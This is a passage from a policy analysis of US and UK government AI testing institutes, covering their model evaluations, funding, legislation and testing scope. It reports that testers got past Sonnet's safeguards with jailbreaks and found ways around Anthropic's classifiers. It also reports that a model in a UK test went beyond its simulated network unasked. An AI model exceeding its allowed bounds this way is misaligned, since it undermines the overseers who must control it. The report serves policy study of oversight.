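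The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had faults in how it used software tools and formatted its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a better-prepared version might have scored higher on many tests. So despite having early access, the government may have underestimated the model that went on sale. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the launch, mentions that the institutes had tested a version of o1 but leaves out their results.

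Sonnet's safeguards did worst of all. US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before it launched the model and, like Alder under the first set of rules in the Heron example, was free to go ahead.

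The release was not necessarily reckless. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and that the result could not by itself establish how risky the model was. Since Sonnet's measured abilities in biology and cyberattack were modest, its weak safeguards were less dangerous than they would have been in a more capable model.

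The tests also offer evidence about the suspicion that developers would shape their own evaluations. UK AISI had built 32 of its 47 cyber challenges privately, so developers could not have trained their models on them. US AISI's cyber test used public challenges, which are easier for others to check but may appear in a model's training data. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped US AISI with its biology and cyber work on o1, so the companies got the government expertise they had asked for. Neither summary indicates that a developer chose the questions, though the developers did control the version of the model and the time available.

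### Faults that testers found in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. The testing had changed a good deal since the o1 report. The testers now spent much of their time attacking safeguards and finished products, and the companies made repairs between rounds of attacks.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and software for a user. CAISI kept testing it after the launch in July and found two previously unknown security flaws that a sophisticated attacker could have exploited. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI apparently found the flaws in the version customers were already using, which supports the decision to have the 2024 agreements cover access after release.

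UK AISI concentrated on the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological weapons. The work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly weekly, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some protections removed, prototypes of new safeguards and internal policy documents. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing a method to get past all of them now took considerable skill, and anyone doing so would probably have set off enough warnings to lose their account.

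Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get forbidden answers out of its models. The testing covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Testers found a range of ways around the filters, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic supplied versions of its models at every level of protection, from none to full, and was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

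The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include. Neither account describes a fault the company chose not to fix or a launch it postponed because of a finding. But the institutes supported the accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' posts.

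Voluntary testing led companies to make repairs that no law required, some of them substantial. It is much less clear what companies would do if a repair were very expensive. A fix that takes one business day costs almost nothing, and Anthropic's redesign presumably cost more, but neither is comparable to holding back a flagship model for several months.

In these accounts, OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can go deeper and achieve more than single evaluations before a launch, and Anthropic said much the same. There is a good technical case for this, since testers who know a system well find subtler faults. Ongoing testing also suits developers commercially, because testing that continues from one product to the next never has to finish before a launch. It would be less useful to a government that wanted a clear verdict on a model by a certain date.

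In 2024, NIST presented the agreements as a way to advance safe and trustworthy AI. CAISI later began to describe the work as a service to the companies. NIST wrote that President Trump's AI Action Plan had tasked CAISI with protecting the private sector from AI security risks.

### The 2026 agreements and the missing announcement

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was now the only one of the best-known frontier developers without an announced testing agreement with the institute. Yet two years earlier, Nick Clegg had said that Meta's principal relationship was with the Americans. Meta did belong to the institute's consortium, a larger group of companies that supported its work.

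The new agreements covered evaluations before and after release and other research, as the 2024 ones had. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they built on earlier partnerships, which it does not name, that CAISI had "renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a Commerce Department spokesperson who said the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running under updated memoranda. CAISI had therefore rewritten the 2024 terms, again without publishing them.

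NIST's descriptions of the agreements suggest some of the changes. In 2024 it described safety research across a range of risks. In the new announcement it put national security first and added the purpose of informing the government about "the state of international AI competition". It also said the agreements would drive "voluntary product improvements". NIST had not mentioned a duty to act on findings in 2024, and the word "voluntary" now made it fairly plain that there was none.

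In the same announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The number seems to include tests of models that were already public, because the sentence before it is about assessment both before and after release. Even so, 40 tests in less than two years is far more than the handful of reports the institute has published, and most of what it learned has stayed with officials and the developers.

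Testers had also gained deeper access. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This wording does not commit developers to doing so, and NIST did not name the companies or models in the announcement. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests and give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models would be tested in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. NIST describes the evaluations that CAISI leads as unclassified, so other agencies may do most of the classified testing.

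The software industry was pleased. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place in government to evaluate models and bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". He also wanted the federal government to lead the evaluation of frontier models. OpenAI had argued for both in August 2024, and the industry's position had hardly changed since then, despite a new president and a new name for the institute.

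By the following Monday, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's general page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to her questions.

In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) dated the page's removal to Friday, May 8, and cited a Washington Post report that attributed it to "sensitivity" at the White House. At the time, Commerce officials and national-security aides were fighting over who should test new models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were ordered to take the page down but were given no explanation. The dispute is a plausible reason for the removal, but the only evidence for it comes from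 unnamed officials.

None of these reports suggests that the government or the companies canceled the agreements. The announcement's text also survives, for instance in the copy NIST emailed to subscribers. But the memoranda were still unpublished, so for a time the government had withdrawn its only official description of what three of the world's largest AI developers had agreed to. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that CAISI had also been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (U.S. Senate, 2026).

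## Requests to fund the US institute and write it into law

The Commerce Department could withdraw its May 2026 announcement on its own, because the institute belongs entirely to the executive branch. One commerce secretary has already renamed the institute, and a later one could close it. Frontier developers knew of this weakness early, and in 2024 most of the best-known ones asked Congress to fund the institute and establish it by law.

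### What a statute would add, and what money would add

Congress decides separately whether to set up an agency or program and whether to fund it. An authorization is a law that creates the agency or program, defines its duties and often includes a suggested funding level. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one year. Congress can authorize a program without ever funding it, or fund one it has never authorized, and the latter is roughly what it has done with the institute.

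An authorization would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the institute or redirecting it by memo. An appropriation with a guaranteed minimum would stop the department from underfunding it. The institute has had neither, but it outlived Biden's order, and by then Congress had allowed NIST to spend money on it. A letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) gives the limit as $10 million a year "to establish and operate" the institute.

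That permission is weak. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the instructions that came with the money for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of it going through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have spent much less on CAISI without defying Congress.

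### Budgets and staff

The $10 million limit has stayed the same since fiscal 2024, while the models and the number of tests have grown. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists $11.0 million for CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because its figure includes money from other accounts. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigned to it.

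ABC News's one-to-eight ratio would put UK AISI's budget at about $80 million a year. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, claimed that UK AISI had "10x more staff and 10x more funding" than its American counterpart. Senator Todd Young's office published his statement in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements for a bill, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but his ratio is close to the one ABC News reported. UK AISI also lists more than £15 million in research grants. That total is more than Congress lets CAISI spend in a year, though the grants may be spread over several years.

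Staff numbers are less certain. Lekas's ratio is the only direct comparison here, and it comes from a lobbyist.

The Trump administration itself asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal. The same request would cut NIST as a whole from about $1.18 billion (excluding projects added by members of Congress) to $854 million. Part of CAISI's increase was for testing, including for cyberattack and for chemical and biological threats, and part was for promoting the adoption of American AI abroad. In June 2026 the House and Senate were still working on their versions, and CAISI's reported budget had not risen by November. The full $28 million would be only about a third of either IFP's estimate or the British budget.

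### The letters and bills of 2024

In the first request, on April 23, 2024, more than 80 organizations asked Congress to give NIST the roughly $48 million it had requested for AI research, standards and testing, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped lead the effort. Only part of that sum would have gone to the institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the request, but Anthropic, Google and Meta did not. Congress did not provide the money. It had already cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% for fiscal 2024, and it extended that reduced funding through fiscal 2025.

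The request for a statute drew wider support. On October 21, 2024, more than 60 companies and groups sent the leaders of both houses a letter, which SIIA (2024) published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed it, but xAI did not. The signatories asked Congress to pass a law before the end of the year to "codify and provide the resources for" an institute for research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". They argued that other countries were founding their own institutes and would write the rules if the United States did not.

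The letter backed a House bill and a Senate bill. The House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497; U.S. Congress, 2024), came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, with the leaders of the House science committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also endorsed it individually, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), came from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican.

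H.R. 9497 would have required NIST to establish a testing center, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". It authorized $10 million for a single year, the same amount NIST could already spend, and the whole section would have expired after six years. It explicitly gave the center no new enforcement power and required no company to share data with it, so a developer could legally have ignored the center. The October letter asked for pre-deployment testing, which the House bill does not mention.

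One clause would have given developers a new protection by barring federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company gave NIST for this work to regulate that company. Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, had submitted its model Heron under this bill, and the testers had found the code for attacking water plants. A state regulator that wanted to act might have had to establish the danger from other evidence. The clause could be read as covering the testers' own findings or only what Alder had told them. Under either reading, it would have made sharing a model less risky for a company, so more companies might well have shared theirs.

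The Senate bill, S. 4178, was somewhat more ambitious. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares it with the House bill. S. 4178 would have set up a program to test AI systems for abilities such as autonomous cyberattack, but developers of general-purpose models could choose whether to take part. The bill specified no funding amount. It would have let the institute appoint 30 staff, compared with 15 under the House bill, and protected companies' confidential material from public disclosure. The Future of Life Institute considered even 30 extremely restrictive, and thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what either body could achieve.

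The companies were therefore asking for a more permanent version of what they already had. They probably valued the institute's work and also preferred it to the alternatives. The request required little of them, and a permanent institute without powers could serve as an argument against creating one with powers. But a better-funded tester also finds more faults, so a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have had no reason to ask for more resources.

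Neither bill became law before that Congress ended. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the House bill as defunct (*AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024). When Trump's second term began, no statute authorized the institute.

### How the companies responded to the cuts of 2025

On February 19, 2025, within a month of the inauguration, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, most of them employees on probation. Probation usually covers a federal employee's first year, when dismissal is easiest. The plan threatened the institute because it was so new that most of its staff were on probation, as Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) explained the next day. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already announced her departure, and the administration had left the institute's staff out of the American delegation to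 an AI summit in Paris.

The cuts turned out differently from the first reports. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reports that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March. By May, NIST had lost about 420 people, including those who left through voluntary programs such as early retirement. That total was not far below the one originally reported, but it covers the whole agency and does not show how many worked at the institute.

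Advocacy groups objected at once to the planned cuts. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, quoted three of them, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose Alexandra Reeve Givens said that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Neither his article nor the Axios reports mention any frontier developer criticizing the cuts, although OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute six months earlier.

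Industry's first collective response was cautious. On March 10, eight organizations, including the trade associations SIIA, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote to Lutnick, the new commerce secretary. In their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), they warned that "downsizing NIST" would harm the ability of American companies to lead. They did not name the AI Safety Institute, and they accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". All eight signers were associations or advocacy groups, so individual companies may be absent only because they were not invited.

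Some developers also made their case that March in public comments the White House had requested on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) was the most direct, asking the administration to "preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce" and build on the testing agreements. It also asked for a team with both national-security and AI expertise, and for classified computing on which the government could test powerful models. Anthropic argued that developers should have to test for critical national-security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them, and that the government first needed the capacity to produce that evidence.

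OpenAI's response proposed expanding the institute, possibly with a greater focus on national security, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, also told an interviewer that the institute could be companies' main point of contact in the federal government. This was public support for the institute and a proposal for its future role, but it did not address the dismissals.

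Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) summarizes Microsoft's response as including support for NIST, but does not mention the institute separately. The March letter and these reports on the cuts do not name Google or Meta, except where Meyer lists them among the companies that had earlier agreed to help the institute, so their position in early 2025 is best treated as unknown.

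Anthropic went further in May, when it signed a letter, published by Public Knowledge, that asked Congress for the same $47.7 million NIST had requested in 2024. The letter named the AI Safety Institute in its second paragraph. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the 24 signers. OpenAI and Microsoft had signed the 2024 funding letter but did not sign this one. On April 21, 2026, about a year later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent another funding letter. SIIA took part, but none of the 26 signers was a frontier developer.

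| Letter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024: more money for NIST's AI work | signed | no | no | signed | no |
| October 2024: a statute for the institute | signed | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| March 2025: against shrinking NIST | no | no | no | no | no |
| May 2025: more money for NIST's AI work | no | signed | no | no | no |
| April 2026: more money for NIST and CAISI | no | no | no | no | no |

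Individual developers gave the institute clearly less public support in 2025, when it most needed it, than in October 2024. The evidence does not show that they supported the institute while that was popular in Washington and abandoned it when it became awkward. A company could have lobbied officials privately or left the matter to its trade association, and both were sensible ways to approach an administration that was hostile to the word "safety". Anthropic had not signed the first funding letter either, when signing carried little political risk.

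Lutnick renamed the institute on June 3, which settled that it would survive. He explained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This description is strange because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

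Most of the duties Lutnick listed were familiar. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government matched what Lehane had suggested in March, though the department may not have taken the idea from OpenAI.

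The developers had also shown that they would accept a name without the word "safety". H.R. 9497, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed in 2024, would have named the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. After the renaming, OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI and praised the collaboration that September. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's strengthening of safety testing and noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what Anthropic had asked for. None of this shows that the developers approved of Lutnick's reasons for the renaming.

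### OpenAI's plan for a permanent institute

OpenAI made its most detailed request on June 2, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint proposed making CAISI the world's leading institution for evaluating frontier models, and it put building the institute ahead of giving it new tasks.

OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, with "clear statutory authorities and sufficient funding". This goes further than the 2024 House bill OpenAI endorsed, which would have lasted six years. The blueprint does not name a sum, so "sufficient" could mean the administration's $28 million or IFP's $84 million. The higher figure seems more likely, because OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate models, write safety standards, certify private assessors, give grants to new testing organizations and coordinate with other governments.

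The blueprint also proposed that CAISI's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another official of cabinet rank. CAISI is now part of NIST, so its director is further from the cabinet, and H.R. 9497 would have left the head of NIST in charge. Reporting directly to a secretary would make it easier for the director to get help from the intelligence agencies and to be heard when a test went badly. But the institute would lose some of the distance from politics that comes with being part of a technical agency. CAISI later reported informally to the White House, which the blueprint had not proposed.

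OpenAI wanted CAISI to have hiring rules like those of CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes semiconductor factories, so that it could recruit technical experts quickly and pay them competitively. CAISI competes for the same people as OpenAI and Anthropic, so ordinary government salaries and months of paperwork put it at a serious disadvantage. Under the proposal, experienced researchers could also serve for a limited time before returning to the private sector. A tester who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and the blueprint does not include rules on such conflicts of interest.

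The CHIPS program also shows the limits of good hiring rules. In February 2025, according to Axios, NIST planned to dismiss 57% of the program's incentives staff and 67% of its research and development staff. Like the institute's staff, they were vulnerable because most were recent hires. Congress had created the program by statute, but that did not exempt its employees from the planned cuts. An authorization would make CAISI hard to abolish, but an administration that disliked its work could still leave it with very few staff.

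Finally, OpenAI asked in the blueprint for CAISI to have access to classified computing systems that can run frontier models. Anthropic had asked for classified computing more than a year earlier. When a test involves secret information, the model has to run on machines cleared for it. The government could build these systems, borrow them from another agency or rent them from a commercial provider. The evaluations that CAISI leads are unclassified, so Congress or the department would have to widen CAISI's role before it could make full use of such a system. OpenAI also wanted national-security agencies to lend CAISI staff and data immediately.

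OpenAI proposed that a duty to be tested should begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but the blueprint does not define "enough". If Congress passed the statute without funding CAISI, the duty might never take effect.

### The 2026 bills

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would authorize CAISI at NIST and set up shared AI testing facilities. Young's office published endorsements from three advocacy groups, a research center and SIIA. None came from a frontier developer, although the six largest signers of the October 2024 letter had backed the earlier version. The developers may have supported the new bill elsewhere, or may have been focused on broader federal legislation by then.

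The House science committee also returned to the subject with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, a replacement text for the AI Security and Innovation Act. The new text amends the same 2020 law as H.R. 9497 did, and its main section has the same heading, which suggests that the committee was building on its earlier bill.

A more ambitious proposal appeared in June. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would write CAISI into law and assign it to develop standards and voluntary guidance for AI models and to study and reduce national-security risks. Developers would gain a permanent institute whose guidance they could decline to follow. But the same draft would preempt state laws for three years, so members of Congress could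 not vote to secure CAISI without also voting for preemption.

OpenAI gave qualified support to a proposal from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which was apparently the same draft. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called it "a productive step forward" and considered many of its provisions worthy of support, adding that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. He did not endorse the whole proposal or say which provisions he disliked. He repeated that federal law should strengthen CAISI, but he also wanted Congress to consider carefully CAISI's role alongside the rest of the government. That was a little less definite than the blueprint, which six weeks earlier had called for CAISI to be the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety".

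Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. In July, Lehane was still calling the Obernolte and Trahan proposal a discussion draft, meaning it was circulating for comment before formal introduction. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as H.R. 9497 did two years earlier, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

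## Arguments for limiting government tests to national-security risks

A law that made CAISI permanent would also have to define what the center tests for. Several of the largest developers asked the White House for a scope close to the national-security one that both governments adopted in 2025, and some advocates who don't sell models agreed with them.

### The case for a narrow scope

Developers most often argue that the government has knowledge about national-security risks that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House in its *FMF Response* (2025) that the government's expertise and intelligence on weapons "does not exist outside of government". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked officials to evaluate models where they have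 "unique expertise", and gave national security, cyber threats, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers as examples. OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) asked the government to share "classified threat intelligence" with companies to help them reduce such risks themselves.

This is a clear reason to limit government tests to security risks, since intelligence agencies have no secret knowledge about other problems, such as whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice. It is a weaker reason for the institute to run the tests. In October 2024, a White House national security memorandum assigned the tests that relied most on secrets to other agencies, with nuclear tests going to the Department of Energy and classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency. US AISI was to lead the unclassified tests.

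Another argument is that national-security risks could cause more harm than other AI risks. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) chose risks whose harm would be "severe, difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) placed "the most plausible catastrophic risks" of the next four years in biology and cybersecurity, and warned of "power-grid-wrecking cyberweapons". A developer can correct a biased model with an update, though too late for anyone who has already lost a job offer, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread.

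ARI ranks catastrophes only against one another, however, and many smaller harms are already common. Whether a rare disaster deserves more testing than a frequent crime depends partly on how likely the disaster is, which the tests are meant to help find out. That supports testing for weapons first, but it doesn't show that testers should ignore everything else.

A narrow scope is also easier to defend in Washington, because almost nobody thinks a model should be free to explain how to make nerve gas. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that equipping the government to guard against risks such as AI-assisted weapons development "should be a bipartisan priority". MacKenzie credited the institute's survival under a new name to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Speech and bias are much more divisive, because a tester who measures whether a model treats political opinions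 fairly has to decide what fair treatment is, and one party will usually dislike the answer. The 2024 memorandum directed US AISI to consider discrimination, bias and "freedom of expression" where appropriate, and eight months later Lutnick complained of "censorship".

The institute's survival is some evidence for the political argument. But the narrower scope has not brought CAISI more money or kept its testers entirely out of disputes about speech. The U.S. Department of Commerce also assigned CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, which can mean judging Chinese models' answers about politics.

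Finally, a small staff has to choose which risks to test for. In its 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration asked US AISI to try to test at least two models within 180 days, a modest target. That deadline applied only to tests for national-security threats, while tests for bias and privacy were to happen "as appropriate". The administration had therefore already put security first, though it kept other risks in scope.

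Staffing seems to be only part of the explanation, because UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI and stopped working on bias in the same year. A staff shortage is also a reason to postpone some tests until there is money for them, but neither government has announced plans to resume work on bias when its institute is larger.

Developers also have a commercial interest in a narrow scope. Google asked for an international norm of "home government" testing, under which a model that passed "narrowly targeted" American tests could enter other markets without being tested again. Governments can agree much more easily on what counts as help with a nerve agent than on what counts as bias, so other countries would be less likely to accept the results of a wider test. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse, and that the businesses using a model often understand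 its risks best. An official finding that the model itself was biased would draw attention back to the developer.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic's March 2025 submission was the most specific about testing. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly "for potential national security uses and misuses". It asked the institute to build on its agreements with companies and advance "third-party testing of AI systems for national security risks", giving "biological weapon and cybersecurity risks" as examples.

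Anthropic supported this with a finding that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

The word "uses" meant that the government would look for military and intelligence advantages as well as dangers. The 2024 memorandum had expressly excluded the search for such advantages from US AISI's role and left it to the agencies that might use the models. Anthropic addressed its request to the federal government as a whole, so it may not have meant the institute.

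Anthropic did not ask the institute to test for bias, consumer harm or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily correct or stop it. Anthropic evidently did take autonomy seriously. It proposed that the Department of Energy and the director of national intelligence study how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", and it predicted in the same submission that systems able to reason on their own for days or weeks could emerge as soon as late 2026.

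By June 2026 the developers' lists of risks had changed. OpenAI named cyber and CBRN threats, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and progress toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic named biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research and development. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) named only cyber and CBRN threats.

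The table compares these lists with the government's own. "No" means that the document does not name the risk as something to test for.

| Document | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear or radiological | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Bias, privacy or speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI's remit, October 2024 | yes | yes | yes | no (Energy Department) | in part: autonomous malicious behavior | in part: building other dangerous models | as appropriate |
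| Anthropic, March 2025 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| OpenAI and Google, March 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| CAISI's remit, June 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Google, June 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| EO 14409, June 2026 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

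The documents are not perfectly comparable. The 2025 lists give examples, introduced by words like "including" or "such as", so an omission is weak evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 lists mainly describe tests that developers would have to run themselves, but both companies also wanted others to check for the same risks. OpenAI asked CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and to treat measuring recursive self-improvement as urgent. Anthropic wanted independent evaluators to assess all four of its risks, and thought a government agency might eventually supplement or replace those evaluators.

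With those cautions, the claim that companies wanted a national-security-only institute is partly right. They wanted to leave out bias, privacy and speech, which no company list includes. OpenAI's preference predated the second Trump administration. In August 2024, it was already content to leave bias in hiring to the states. But OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond a strict national-security scope by adding two risks that the 2025 remit does not name.

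Google stayed closest to the government's list, but Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, soon went further. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body that would test for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A model that deceives its testers is also harder to control, so his proposal was somewhat closer to the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic.

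The lists probably grew for two reasons. The technology had changed, and OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. The audience may also have mattered. The companies wrote their March 2025 submissions for a new administration that disliked the word "safety", and weapons were the least controversial subject to raise. Anthropic's prediction about autonomous systems suggests that the company already had wider concerns and chose not to press them.

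The companies also tend to mention "public safety" alongside "national security". OpenAI and Google do so in their 2026 proposals, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its new testing agreements as covering "national security and large-scale public safety risks". "Public safety" could include many risks that "national security" does not, such as an accident involving no enemy.

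### Loss of control and automated research

On a strict reading, a national-security risk involves an enemy, such as a hostile state or a terrorist who uses the model as a weapon, but loss of control can happen without one. UK AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 produced a limited example, in which the model went beyond the simulated network though nobody had asked it to. A test that recorded only how well the model could hack would have missed this more worrying result.

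Automated research fits the strict reading even less well, because a model that improves other models does not directly harm anyone. Anthropic included it because it could "accelerate or amplify" the other three risks, leaving developers and governments less time to prepare. The work may also happen inside a company, on a model it has no plans to release, so a test done only before release could come too late or never happen. OpenAI therefore wanted periodic outside assessments that would also cover "highly capable internal deployments".

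The Biden administration had defined national-security risks more broadly. Its 2024 memorandum listed as possible threats a model's ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and its ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security". On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic were partly asking the government to resume work it had already begun. The joint tests of late 2024 had measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could improve another AI model.

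CAISI's 2025 remit directs the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", though it does not forbid testing for loss of control. In 2025 an official could reasonably have doubted that loss of control was a demonstrable risk, but that position is much harder to defend after the Mythos 5 test.

The usual arguments for a narrow scope only partly justify including these two risks. Both could be at least as severe as a cyberattack, so the argument from severity applies fully. The argument from secret knowledge hardly applies, because OpenAI and Anthropic know far more about how their models behave than any intelligence agency does. The case for a government tester has to rest on independence instead. A developer in a close race has a reason to judge its own model controllable, and OpenAI expects recursive self-improvement to "increase competitive pressures". Adding the two risks would also give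 a small staff more work, which helps explain why OpenAI asked for money and staff first.

Executive Order 14409 is narrower than any of the company lists. Under the text in the Federal Register, a model qualifies for the order's voluntary review only if it has "advanced cyber capabilities." If Heron, the model in the earlier example, could coach an amateur through growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking, it would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still examine it under a testing agreement. OpenAI was nevertheless willing to accept a government process that covered only part of its own list. It called the order "an important step forward" in its blueprint, and six weeks later Lehane wrote favorably of the plan to test models' cyber capabilities.

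### Harms with no federal tester

In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) described the renaming of US AISI as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie had called the same event a continuation of the institute's core mission. The table partly supports both views. Tests for weapons and cyberattack continued, but the institute was no longer instructed to consider discrimination, privacy and the safety of individuals. None of the 2026 company proposals assigns that work to another federal tester.

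The change probably affected what the institute was allowed to test more than what it actually tested. The published summaries of the late 2024 tests contain no results on bias or privacy, so the institute seems to have barely used the permission that the government withdrew. Critics can still object that nobody in the federal government is now responsible for testing new models for the harms that most users are more likely to encounter. The general reply is that other agencies and laws already deal with those harms, though this is truer of some harms than of others.

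Google argued that whatever is illegal without AI is also illegal with it, and this argument works fairly well for bias. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a model screens them. Google had also argued in its 2025 submission that risk depends on the setting, since an autocorrect feature and a medical tool in an emergency room need different rules. This is a serious point, because much of the bias in a hiring system comes from how an employer sets it up, and testers who examined only the underlying model would miss that bias.

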